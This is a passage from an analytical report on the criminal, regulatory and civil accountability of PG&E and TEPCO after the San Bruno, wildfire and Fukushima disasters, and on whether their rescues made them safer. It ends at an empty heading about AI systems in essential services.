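In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in the case that followed the San Bruno gas explosion. Five were wilful violations of the pipeline safety law, including failures to correct bad records and to assess at-risk pipes. The sixth was obstruction. The company gave accident investigators a policy document and then tried to withdraw it, saying it was an unapproved draft, according to *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The jury acquitted PG&E on six other safety counts.

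In January 2017, Judge Thelton Henderson gave PG&E the maximum sentence of a $3 million fine and five years' probation. KQED's *PG&E Gets $3M Fine for San Bruno Blast, Must Advertise Its Conviction* reported that prosecutors had sought $562 million under a law that allows fines of up to twice what an offender gained or its victims lost, but that part of the case had ended before sentencing. PG&E also had to accept an outside monitor, perform 10,000 hours of community service and spend up to $3 million advertising its crimes, mostly in about 12,500 television commercials. San Bruno's mayor called the fine "pocket change" but welcomed the monitor.

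Prosecutors had also wanted PG&E to tie its bonuses more closely to safety. PG&E replied that safety already made up half of the criteria, and that the change could encourage employees to underreport accidents. Henderson did not order the change. The concern about underreporting has some merit when bonuses depend on figures that employees supply, but not when they depend on something outsiders can count, such as burned houses.

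### Five years of probation

Judge William Alsup took over the case later in 2017. The sentence was mainly about gas pipelines, but it also barred PG&E from committing any other crime, which gave Alsup a reason to examine its power lines.

After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed that PG&E switch off lines threatened by uncleared trees before each windstorm. PG&E objected that its customers depended on electricity, and Alsup reluctantly urged the step instead of ordering it. PG&E later adopted shutoffs of its own, then narrowed them after complaints about the outages. In September 2020, a tree fell on a live PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. That December, Alsup proposed requiring PG&E to consider which lines it had cleared of trees when deciding which to switch off, Claims Journal reported.

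He ordered PG&E to improve its inspections and records of transmission tower parts, and to hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own. But he could not run the grid, and he had no strong penalty to impose if PG&E broke the terms of its probation. A person who does so can go to prison, while PG&E faced only further conditions or another fine.

In *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the court's effort to rehabilitate PG&E, "I must acknowledge failure." By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, which killed 113 people and burned 23,956 structures. He called the company "a continuing menace to California".

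He blamed two of PG&E's habits. The company hired contractors to find dangerous trees, which saved money and let it blame the contractors in court when a tree started a fire. It was also reluctant to turn off the power. The line that started the Dixie Fire in 2021 served three customers. Two had already lost power and the third had a battery, yet PG&E left the line live for most of a day while a fallen tree heated up against it.

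Alsup thought PG&E should probably be split into at least two companies, one of them serving the areas of high fire risk, but he left that decision to others. Several victims asked him to extend the probation. The closest precedent seemed to forbid probation longer than five years, and federal prosecutors did not ask him to extend it. He estimated that PG&E needed at least seven more years to catch up on its tree work, so the probation would have been too short to correct the neglect even if the company had cooperated fully.

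### The guilty plea over the Camp Fire

In June 2020 PG&E's outgoing chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty on the company's behalf in a Butte County court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people, but in one case the district attorney could not prove that PG&E had caused the death, according to KPBS. PG&E was fined $3.48 million, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*, and paid another $500,000 towards the investigation.

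The prosecutors explained the small fine in a report that The Utility Reform Network (2020), the consumer group TURN, later filed with the CPUC. A court cannot jail a corporation. It could have offered probation, but PG&E had said it would decline. Bankruptcy would probably have wiped out any order to compensate victims, because the law protects such orders only when the bankrupt offender is a person. That left fines, with a maximum of $10,000 for each death and $50,000 for the fire:

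84 × $10,000 + $50,000 = $890,000

California adds surcharges that can multiply a criminal fine several times, which probably accounts for the rest of the $3.48 million.

The prosecutors also considered charging individuals. In a civil case, an employer is liable for what its employees do, but California's criminal law does not hold executives responsible just because they run the company. An executive must have taken part in the crime, or have known of the dangerous conduct and been able to control it. The prosecutors believed the wear on the hook that broke had been visible for at least 50 years. Scores of employees should have seen it, but none recorded it. Committees made the decisions, many in the 1980s and 1990s. One division looked after the towers and another the wires, and each apparently assumed the other was responsible for the hooks.

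PG&E as a whole nevertheless had the facts it needed. In 1987 its laboratory examined worn hooks from another section of the same original line. In June 2018 a laboratory report on similar wear elsewhere estimated that the plates holding such hooks would last 97 to 100 years. The hook that failed five months later was at least 97 years old. Nobody had circulated the report or ordered a check of old hooks.

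A court can combine what different employees knew when judging a company, but not when judging an individual employee. The prosecutors' decision was therefore probably right under the law. But the law gives managers a bad incentive, because the less a manager learns about an old line, the harder it is to prosecute them if the line fails.

PG&E's other wildfires of 2017 to 2021 led to no convictions. For the 2017 fires, prosecutors decided they could not prove reckless disregard for human life, according to The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County DA*. Sonoma County brought 33 charges over the Kincade Fire of 2019, and Shasta County brought 31, including manslaughter, over the Zogg Fire, as JURIST's *California utility charged with manslaughter following deadly wildfire* (2021) reported. In April 2022 PG&E agreed to pay $55 million to end the Kincade case and avoid charges over the Dixie Fire.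 A judge dismissed the Zogg charges in 2023, when PG&E agreed to pay $50 million. Because no statutory maximum limits what a company can agree to pay, the settlement over the Zogg Fire's four deaths was 14 times PG&E's fine for 84 manslaughters.

### The CPUC's penalties

The regulator can impose much larger sums than a criminal court. The CPUC's $1.6 billion penalty over San Bruno went mostly to safety work and the state's general fund. For the 2017 and 2018 fires, its staff and PG&E agreed on $1.675 billion. An administrative law judge raised this to $2.137 billion in February 2020, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Response to Settlement Would Impose Penalties in Excess of $2 Billion* (2020) announced. It had three parts:

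- $1.823 billion that PG&E had spent or would spend because of the fires and could not charge to ratepayers
- $114 million of safety improvements and corrections at shareholders' expense
- a $200 million fine payable to the state

PG&E would have paid only the last part as a fine. The first part is a loss to shareholders only if the CPUC would otherwise have let PG&E collect the money. The CPUC might have refused some of it in a prudence review anyway, so the headline figure probably overstates the punishment.

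In May 2020 the CPUC imposed the $200 million fine but permanently suspended it. PG&E had warned that the fine could endanger investors' promise to buy $9 billion of new shares, money it needed to leave bankruptcy. The CPUC also said it did not want to reduce the money available to victims, according to YubaNet. Commissioner Clifford Rechtschaffen admitted the suspension was "deeply unsatisfying to many", Utility Dive reported. The CPUC's public advocates objected that the suspension would encourage PG&E "to devise future stratagems to avoid penalties", according to KTVU's *Regulators waive $200M fine on PG&E for causing deadly fires*.

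The worry about victims was reasonable, because Marin Clean Energy, a public electricity supplier, had told the CPUC that PG&E's plan would take fines out of the capped sum for the Fire Victim Trust. But the CPUC could have required PG&E alone to pay the fine, a few years later. A delayed payment worth about 2 percent of the money raised from new shares probably would not have driven the investors away.

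### Six steps towards losing the licence

When the CPUC approved PG&E's bankruptcy plan, it also created a series of steps with increasingly strong measures. PG&E normally moves through them one at a time, but the CPUC can place it directly on a higher step.

| Step | Example of a trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced reporting | Too little progress on safety work | PG&E must submit a plan to correct the problem and report on it |
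| 2. Oversight of management | Apparent misconduct leads to the loss of 1,000 or more homes or commercial buildings | More inspections and quarterly appearances before the CPUC |
| 3. Independent monitor | PG&E loses its safety certificate | An outsider oversees operations and must certify the plan |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | Gross negligence that threatens public safety | An outsider takes full responsibility for carrying out the plan |
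| 5. Receiver | PG&E fails to carry out the step 4 plan | The CPUC asks a court to put a receiver in charge |
| 6. Licence review | A receiver cannot restore safe service | The CPUC may add conditions to the licence or revoke it |

PG&E wanted at least 12 months between the higher steps, arguing that investors would otherwise fear a rapid escalation and charge more for capital. The California Public Utilities Commission replied that a defined process gave investors more certainty than before, since the commission could already open a case to revoke PG&E's licence at any time. The public advocates complained that PG&E could destroy 999 buildings a year without triggering step 2. The commission kept the threshold but said it could still penalize PG&E for smaller fires in the usual ways.

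The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has used its enhanced oversight and enforcement process once, according to its *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. In 2020 PG&E cleared trees along about 1,800 miles of line, but less than 5 percent of that work was on the lines with the highest risk, Courthouse News reported. The commissioners put PG&E on step 1 of the process in April 2021. The Dixie Fire started three months later, and in August the CPUC's president opened an inquiry into whether to move PG&E to a higher step. PG&E stayed on step 1 until 1 December 2022, when the CPUC decided that the company had corrected the problem and let it leave the process.

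Losing the safety certificate is a weak trigger for step 3. TURN argued in August 2020 that a company with 85 new felony convictions could not be "in good standing", as AB 1054 requires. But the law lets a utility meet that test by agreeing to carry out the findings of its latest safety review. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) reports that PG&E again received a certificate as its probation ended.

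Revoking the licence is also a remote threat. The CPUC cancelled the licences of 149 telephone companies in 2010 and 2012, but their customers could generally switch to another company. San Francisco urged the CPUC to work out who would supply PG&E's customers well before it reached step 6. Without that work, step 4 is probably the strongest threat, because it takes control away from managers while leaving the network, the staff and the owners in place.

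### The trial of TEPCO's executives

More than 5,700 Fukushima residents filed a criminal complaint over the nuclear accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. Public prosecutors dropped the case. In Japan, a panel of 11 randomly chosen citizens can review such a decision, and if it votes twice for an indictment, a court must appoint lawyers to prosecute. This panel voted twice to indict, and in February 2016 the court-appointed lawyers charged former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, with professional negligence resulting in death and injury.

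The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025, and they became final on 11 March. The Japan Times (2025) reported that more than 50 people protested outside the court.

The case against TEPCO's executives depended on a 2002 earthquake warning, which was the basis for the company's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami. Japan's Supreme Court held that the warning was not considered reliable enough for the executives to predict a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday.

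### The ¥13 trillion judgment

TEPCO's shareholders used the same evidence in a civil suit. They first wanted the company's auditors to sue the executives. When the auditors did not, the shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf in March 2012, so any damages would go to the company. They initially sought ¥22 trillion from five former executives, Fortune (2022) reported.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13.321 trillion. CNIC's *News Watch* attributes ¥1.6 trillion of this to decommissioning and ¥4.6 trillion to decontamination and related work, which leaves ¥7.1 trillion for compensation to victims. The Tokyo High Court overturned the entire award on 6 June 2025.

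| Ruling | View of the tsunami forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| District Court, criminal, 2019 | The executives could not have foreseen the disaster | Acquittal |
| District Court, civil, 2022 | The government's assessment was "scientifically credible" | Four executives liable |
| Supreme Court, criminal, March 2025 | The 2002 warning was not reliable enough | Acquittals upheld |
| High Court, civil, June 2025 | The forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate action | Award cancelled |

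Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts, which could explain why the criminal and civil judges first disagreed, but not why the High Court reversed the civil ruling. The 2022 judges thought the forecast was credible enough that careful directors would have acted on it. The High Court required a more urgent warning, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, and there appears to have been no final ruling by December 2026.

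The High Court's test takes too little account of how large the harm could be. A forecast with a one-in-ten chance of being right can easily justify protecting a nuclear plant's backup generators, even if it isn't "pressing". The shareholders had suggested such a measure, an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). But directors of a large company receive many uncertain warnings, and a court sees only the one that came true. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents.

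The size of the award made little practical difference. The four retired executives could have paid TEPCO only a tiny part of the ¥13 trillion, and a judgment that large deters directors no more than one for everything they own. A smaller liability, perhaps several years' pay, would be easier to collect, and judges might be more willing to impose it.

### Who pays a fine

The criminal fines on PG&E were small relative to its profits. State senator Jerry Hill told KQED that the San Bruno fine was a "minor" sentence for a company making over a billion dollars in profit. The table uses a profit of $1 billion a year, so it slightly overstates how long PG&E needed to earn each sum.

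| Penalty on PG&E | Amount | Time to earn it | Compared with damages paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal fine, San Bruno | $3 million | 1 day | Under 1% of about $500 million |
| CPUC penalty, San Bruno | $1.6 billion | 19 months | About 3 times |
| Criminal fine, Camp Fire | $3.5 million | 1 day | 0.01% of the $25.5 billion bankruptcy settlement |
| CPUC penalty, 2017 and 2018 fires, without the suspended fine | $1.94 billion | 23 months | 8% of the same settlement |

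The usual argument against larger fines is that customers or victims end up paying them. Customers do not pay directly, because the CPUC can keep a penalty out of bills. It expected its 2020 decision to make household bills about 3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Customers may pay indirectly if investors ask for a higher return from a company that faces large fines.

A fine can hurt victims more while they are still waiting for their money. If Marin Clean Energy was right, a $200 million fine during the bankruptcy would have cost them the full $200 million. After PG&E left bankruptcy, the Fire Victim Trust owned about 22 percent of the company, so the same fine would have cost it about $44 million. By 2024 the Trust had sold its shares, so the fine would have cost it nothing. Protecting victims is therefore a good reason to delay a fine but a poor reason to cancel it.

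The argument against fines applies more strongly to TEPCO. The Japanese state has held a majority of the company's votes since 2012 and expects to recover trillions of yen from it, so a fine would mostly move public money from one account to another.

### Boards, bonuses and control

The alternative is to penalise the people who make the decisions. Both companies changed their leaders. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, resigned in 2011, and Katsumata left the following year as the state took control. PG&E's chief executive, Geisha Williams, resigned in January 2019, just before the company announced its bankruptcy, and Johnson left in June 2020. PG&E replaced most of its directors in 2019 and again in 2020.

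Replacing the board removed people who had presided over the disasters, but a new board inherits the same old lines and the same backlog of tree work. Rapid turnover also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for maintenance decisions whose effects appear 20 years later, which was one of the Butte County prosecutors' main difficulties.

To make responsibility clearer, the CPUC required PG&E to have a chief risk officer and a chief safety officer, who can go directly to the board's safety committees and must report regularly to the regulator. The public advocates wanted to name the chief executive as the "Accountable Officer" for safety, as Canada's energy regulator does. That might have helped more, because an executive with a personal duty to know the condition of the lines could not so easily use ignorance as a defense.

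Withholding bonuses is a more precise penalty because it affects managers without taking money from victims or the grid. The legislature let SB 492, which would have banned bonuses after large fires, die in 2026. The ban would not have affected managers who had saved money on maintenance and left before the fire. To penalize them, a company would have to hold back part of their pay for many years and cancel it if the equipment they had neglected caused a disaster.

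## Whether the rescued companies became safer

A rescue can make a company less safe if its managers expect another one, because they then have less to lose from the next disaster. It can make the company safer if it brings money for repairs and closer supervision. Since its rescue, PG&E has spent much more on prevention, and its equipment starts far fewer fires in the most dangerous places. If the expectation of another rescue had been the stronger influence, the company would probably have neglected prevention and started more fires in the same weather. But most of the improvement came from a cheap change to existing equipment, which did not depend on the rescue. TEPCO has had no second meltdown, but meltdowns are so rare that this proves little, and the company's behavior is better evidence.

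### PG&E's fires since 2019

PG&E's equipment went on starting destructive fires during the bankruptcy and after it.

| Fire | Acres | Buildings destroyed | Deaths | Cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kincade, October 2019 | 77,758 | 374 | 0 | $1.3 billion |
| Zogg, September 2020 | about 56,000 | about 200 | 4 | about $0.4 billion |
| Dixie, July 2021 | 963,309 | 1,311 | 0 | at least $2.15 billion |
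| Mosquito, September 2022 | 76,788 | 78 | 0 | $0.1 billion paid by the end of 2025 |
| Sites, June 2024 | 19,195 | 0 | 0 | Not published |

The Dixie estimate leaves out most federal claims, which PG&E says could be significant because the fire burned about 685,000 acres of national forest. The US Forest Service had not announced the cause of the Mosquito Fire by February 2026, though its initial assessment was that the fire started near a PG&E line.

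Kincade began while PG&E was bankrupt, so it is weak evidence of the rescue's effect. Zogg and Dixie are more troubling, because both started when a tree hit a power line within about a year after PG&E left bankruptcy. The damage has since been much smaller. From 2023 to 2025, PG&E's fires caused no deaths or injuries, destroyed no buildings and damaged two, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). Filsinger, a consultancy, monitors PG&E for the CPUC under a contract with PG&E and relies mostly on the company's data.

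### Ignitions and the weather

Large fires are too rare to show a trend, so ignitions are a better measure. PG&E must report to the CPUC any fire involving its equipment that spreads more than a metre. The first two columns of figures cover the areas the CPUC classes as having a high fire threat, and come from adding up the fire sizes in Filsinger's report. The last column covers PG&E's whole territory and includes fires too small to report.

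| Year | Reportable ignitions, high-threat areas | Fires of 100 acres or more, high-threat areas | All ignitions, all areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 129 | 1 | 740 |
| 2016 | 122 | 2 | 593 |
| 2017 | 199 | 16 | 855 |
| 2018 | 147 | 2 | 950 |
| 2019 | 116 | 2 | 896 |
| 2020 | 151 | 1 | 957 |
| 2021 | 132 | 3 | 1,382 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 983 |
| 2023 | 64 | 1 | 801 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2 | 1,011 |
| 2025 | 58 | 0 | 879 |

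PG&E's reportable ignitions in high-threat areas fell 43 percent, from an average of 133 a year in 2019–2021 to 76 a year in 2022–2025. Mild weather helped in some years. PG&E adjusts for weather by counting only the ignitions on days of high fire danger and dividing them by the miles of line exposed to that danger. This rate fell steadily from 2017 to 2022, so weather cannot explain the whole decline, but the rate has stayed near its low since.

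Between the same two periods, ignitions of all sizes fell by 40 percent inside the high-threat areas and by only 9 percent outside them. If PG&E had only improved maintenance across its network, ignitions should have fallen more evenly. The difference suggests that the measures PG&E aimed at the dangerous areas caused most of the decline.

It is too early to conclude that the danger of another Camp Fire has passed. In the high-threat areas, four of the 546 reportable ignitions from 2018 to 2021 grew beyond 5,000 acres, as did two of the 304 since then. The chance of an ignition growing that large has barely changed, at roughly 1 in 140. At 58 ignitions a year, PG&E would still expect one such fire about every two and a half years, and no such fires in about two out of three years.

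### Switching lines off before a storm

Turning off a power line is the surest way to stop it from starting a fire. Before a dry windstorm, PG&E cuts power to the lines it considers most dangerous, then inspects them before turning them back on. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts, for 31 of these shutoffs over seven years, 1,442 cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire if the power had been on. Many might not have started one, but even a few fires in such winds could have been disastrous.

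A power shutoff can prevent fires only from the lines that are turned off. On the day the Kincade Fire began, PG&E had turned off local distribution lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line running, and a fault on that line started the fire, according to *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023).

Shutoffs also cause harm. At their peak in October 2019, they cut power to almost a million customer accounts, according to *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020). *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* examined California hospital records from 2013 to 2019 and found that severe shutoffs raised the odds of a same-day emergency visit or admission for breathing problems by 6 percent. The effect was stronger for people with chronic lung disease. PG&E has since used shutoffs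 more selectively, with four in 2025.

### Fast-trip settings

When a branch touches a bare power line, current flows through the branch towards the ground and can set it alight. Protective devices on the line detect this and cut the power, but their normal settings allow a short delay so that a brief, harmless contact does not black out a neighbourhood. On days of high fire risk, PG&E now makes the devices more sensitive, so that they cut the power within a tenth of a second. It tried these fast-trip settings on about half of its lines in areas of high fire threat in 2021 and extended them to the rest in 2022.

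PG&E estimates that the settings prevent 69 percent of ignitions in dangerous conditions, though Filsinger's summary gives 65 percent. The best independent evidence comes from Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, they used weather, terrain and past fires to estimate each of 767 circuits' daily chance of starting a fire, then compared high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced the settings. Ignitions from trees and branches fell by 82 percent, with a plausible range of 67 to 90 percent.

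That is a large effect, and weather probably doesn't explain it, because the days compared were almost equally dangerous. But every high-threat circuit had the new settings by 2022, so there was no untreated group for those years. Other improvements during the same period could account for part of the 82 percent.

They had a better comparison for tree clearing because PG&E had failed to send its crews to the riskiest lines first, which left some uncleared lines that were as dangerous as the cleared ones. The CPUC placed PG&E under enhanced oversight for this failure. Clearing all vegetation within 12 feet of a line reduced ignitions by an estimated 48 percent, with a wide range of 3 to 73 percent.

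### The price of preventing an ignition

PG&E can also wrap its wires in insulation or bury them. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, said in Daily Energy Insider's *Experts cite increasing necessity of undergrounding power lines* that covered wire reduces ignition risk by 65 percent and burial reduces it by 98 percent. Warner and colleagues could not check the figure for covered wire because PG&E had installed too little of it by 2023.

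| Method | Reduction in ignitions | Cost | Rough cost per ignition avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% (Warner and colleagues); 65–69% (PG&E) | $150 million a year, plus outages | $5 million |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% at first, fading as trees regrow | $250,000 a mile | $20 million |
| Covered wire | 65% (PG&E) | No estimate | No estimate |
| Burial | 98% (PG&E) | $3 million a mile | $18 million |

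The last column combines costs from Warner and colleagues with the ignition counts above. Before the fast-trip settings, PG&E had 133 reportable ignitions a year on 25,000 miles of high-threat line, or one for every 188 miles. A buried line lasts about 40 years, so burying a mile of overhead wire avoids about 0.2 ignitions. Replacing that mile takes about 1.25 miles of cable and costs $3.75 million. Clearing trees along a mile of line gives the equivalent of 2.4 years of full protection over a decade. The figure for fast-trip settings assumes they caused 80 percent of the recent fall in ignitions, the share the Berkeley team found for fires started by vegetation.

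These figures are averages, and burying the most dangerous lines is much better value. But fast-trip settings make burial less cost-effective, because they leave fewer fires for it to prevent. At the ignition rate since 2022, the same calculation gives a cost of $31 million per ignition avoided. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and shutoffs together could reduce risk as much as PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles of line, for about $30 billion less.

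Burying power lines still has advantages that these figures don't include. It prevents fires without cutting power, and it protects against the roughly 18 percent of ignitions that fast-trip settings don't prevent. Those advantages could justify the cost for a line above a town with only one road out.

### The harm from outages

Fast-trip settings caused six to seven million customer-hours of lost power a year in 2022 and 2023. An average hour costs about $14 at the values Warner and colleagues assign to different customers, for a total of more than $80 million a year. People who depend on electrical medical devices account for 5 percent of the hours but almost 30 percent of that cost. The cost per ignition in the table includes these losses, but such valuations are uncertain, and a dollar figure poorly measures the danger to someone whose breathing machine stops.

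PG&E's service has become much less reliable. Leaving out the worst storm days, the average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 minutes in 2024 and 224 minutes in 2025. Even the 2025 figure puts PG&E in the bottom quarter of American utilities. The new settings and shutoffs that reduced fires caused part of the increase. Filsinger Energy Partners also blames PG&E's decision, starting in 2017, to move money from reliability projects to wildfire prevention.

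### The condition of the equipment

PG&E's lines now start fewer fires, but many are in no better condition. Outages caused by failed distribution poles rose from 823 in 2020 to 2,903 in 2025, while ignitions from failed poles fell from 80 in 2018 to 6 in 2025. The monitor is still investigating why. One likely explanation is that poles fail more often but the new settings cut the power before a fallen wire can start a fire. If so, PG&E is relying on those settings to make up for deteriorating poles.

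PG&E also still postpones repairs. It found a badly installed clamp in 2021 and gave itself a year to fix it. It inspected the clamp in each of the next three years but left it in place, and in 2025 the clamp started a fire. The monitor checked 400 structures awaiting repair and referred 19 back to PG&E, which decided that five should be repaired sooner. All five had been waiting since 2021 or earlier. PG&E closed more than 65,000 overdue distribution repairs in 2025 and aims to clear the backlog in high-risk areas by 2029.

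The wildfires brought money and scrutiny to PG&E's power lines, but these do not seem to have spread evenly through the rest of the company. Substations have had less attention. In 2023 and 2024 PG&E spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million that regulators had allowed for replacing ageing substation batteries before they failed. Over the same period it spent twice the planned amount on emergency replacements.

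### What the spending suggests about incentives

California's three large utilities now spend about $9 billion a year on reducing wildfire risk, almost double what they spent in 2020. Managers would not do this if their only consideration were that they expected a rescue. But they also have a financial reason to spend, because shareholders earn a return on new equipment. Warner and colleagues cite research suggesting that regulators often set that return 1 to 5 percentage points above what investors need.

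At $3 million a mile, the 334 miles of power lines that PG&E buried in 2025 would have cost about $1 billion. Investors earn a return on that whole amount, but very little on changing the settings of existing devices. The pricing formula, which rewarded PG&E for neglecting cheap maintenance before the Camp Fire, now rewards it for choosing expensive ways to prevent fires.

PG&E's choice of lines to bury adds to this suspicion. Synapse Energy's *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk* found that only 35 percent of 192 miles buried under the company's newer risk model were in the riskiest tenth of its lines. Rock, steep ground and permits may explain some of this, since they often make the riskiest lines harder to bury. PG&E attributes the recent fall in ignitions mainly to shutoffs and fast-trip settings, and says burying, covering and removing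 lines in 2025 together reduced wildfire risk by 5.4 percent.

### Security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's worst known lapses since its rescue concerned security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant its recovery depends on. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a central control room. In early 2021 it emerged that intruder detectors had stopped working at several places around the site, some for more than a month, and that TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place.

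The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA in 2012, gave the detector failures its most serious rating. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so no reactor there could start. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after long inspections and a new review of whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant.

The ban was potentially a much heavier penalty than any fine on PG&E. One reactor was worth about ¥100 billion a year, so a 32-month delay could have cost TEPCO up to ¥270 billion. The real loss was probably smaller, because TEPCO also lacked local consent to restart. NISA had let TEPCO postpone its earthquake checks by more than six years, whereas the NRA stopped TEPCO from earning money that the state, which controlled the company, wanted. This is good evidence that Japan's nuclear regulation has improved, but it tells us little about whether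 TEPCO has.

### The restart of 2026

By custom, a Japanese utility also seeks the agreement of the prefecture and towns around a plant. Niigata's governor agreed in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December. TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, but an alarm interrupted the withdrawal of the control rods. Within hours the company was preparing to shut the reactor down again, according to PINA's *Nuclear reactor owned by Fukushima plant operator TEPCO to shut down again* (2026). TEPCO restarted the reactor in February.

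TEPCO has applied lessons from Fukushima by adding filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026). The used fuel pool at Unit 6 is already 88 percent full, and Japan has no permanent disposal site for the waste.

The next reactor, Unit 7, will start more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule in building a facility to protect it against terrorist attacks, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Neither setback is a sign of recklessness, because a careful operator should stop a reactor when an alarm sounds, and the delay means TEPCO will not run Unit 7 without the protection.

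### Fukushima and TEPCO's culture

The state's takeover in 2012 did not make TEPCO open about bad news. *In the Dark With Tepco* describes how the company denied for months in 2013 that radioactive water was leaking from Fukushima Daiichi into the sea, despite growing evidence.

Removing the melted fuel has gone much more slowly than planned, mostly because the job is difficult and nobody has done it in three wrecked reactors before. TEPCO was supposed to begin by the end of 2021. It stopped its first attempt in August 2024 because workers had put the pipes that push the retrieval device into the reactor in the wrong order. TEPCO had failed to supervise the preparation, which it left to contractors and did not check properly. Its first two samples, in November 2024 and April 2025, together weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

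In *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, an independent inquiry held ten years after the accident, Suzuki concludes that TEPCO's reform plan did not closely examine the causes of the disaster and that change from within "cannot be expected". He also criticises the NRA for what he calls "homework" regulation, in which the regulator sets detailed tasks, the operator completes them, and both then treat the plant as safe. An operator that has completed the tasks has little reason to look for dangers the regulator missed, as TEPCO should have done with the tsunami.

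This criticism has merit, but TEPCO's failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa were more fundamental, because the company had not met even basic requirements. Detailed rules and strict inspections are a reasonable way to regulate such a company, even if they would hold back a better one.

Suzuki also argues that the rescue itself creates a risk to safety. TEPCO has to find hundreds of billions of yen a year for Fukushima, which gives it a strong reason to restart its reactors quickly and to seek politicians' help if the regulator stands in the way. This risk differs from the soft budget constraint because it comes from the amount TEPCO must repay and would exist even if nobody expected a second rescue.

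The economist Masaru Kaneko argues that nuclear companies that depend on outside support have neither the means nor the incentive to manage their plants responsibly. His main example in *In the Dark With Tepco* is Japan Atomic Power, which other utilities kept paying while its reactors stood idle. When the NRA asked about the danger to 1,700 fuel assemblies if their storage pool lost its water, the company replied that air would keep them cool. The example is troubling, but the company stood to lose its reactor if the regulator ruled against it, and a firm without outside support would have had the same reason to play down the risk.

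### Separating the rescue from everything else

PG&E's rescue coincided with new wildfire laws, criminal probation, a new board and intense public anger. Each could have made the company more careful, and no statistical method can separate their effects in a single company. However, the weather-adjusted ignition rate began falling after 2017, before PG&E filed for bankruptcy, so the rescue cannot have started the decline. PG&E introduced fast-trip settings in the summer of 2021, a year after it left bankruptcy and soon after the Dixie Fire began, so the fire is a more likely trigger than the rescue.

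PG&E also did not need the rescue's money to introduce the settings. They are cheap, and the company had been able to borrow even while bankrupt. A public owner or the bondholders could have introduced them with the same engineers. The rescue mattered more for burying lines, which requires investors willing to put up billions, but burial has so far contributed little to the fall in ignitions.

San Diego Gas & Electric is the most useful comparison. After its equipment started wildfires in 2007, the company built a dense network of weather stations, replaced wooden poles with steel ones and began switching off lines in dangerous winds years before PG&E did. It has not caused a comparable disaster since. A utility can therefore become much safer without bankruptcy or a rescue.

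SDG&E had made most of these changes before the CPUC refused in 2017 to let it pass the cost on to customers, so the dates do not support the idea that it improved because its shareholders had to pay. SDG&E also had an easier task than PG&E because its territory is much smaller and has far less forest, a difference reflected in its small share of the payments into the Wildfire Fund. The comparison shows that PG&E could have copied proven methods before 2017, though it might not have been able to achieve the same results.

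SDG&E's success supports only limited conclusions, because Southern California Edison did not go bankrupt either, and fire officials say its equipment sparked the Eaton Fire.

In Japan, comparing TEPCO with Tohoku Electric shows what a more cautious operator could do before the accident, but not how the rescue affected safety. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant survived the same tsunami. The company had built it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea, nearly 5 metres higher than the main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. It made that decision decades before TEPCO's rescue.

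The two companies' restarts are easier to compare, because the same regulator applied the same rules to both. Tohoku restarted a reactor at Onagawa in October 2024, about 15 months before TEPCO's restart, and never received an operating ban like TEPCO's. Tohoku also had to stop its reactor within days because of an equipment fault, so TEPCO's trouble in January 2026 was fairly ordinary. TEPCO's security failures were unusual, but it had falsified repair records long before it was rescued, so its carelessness may simply have continued from before the rescue.

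## What the two cases suggest about AI systems that essential services depend on

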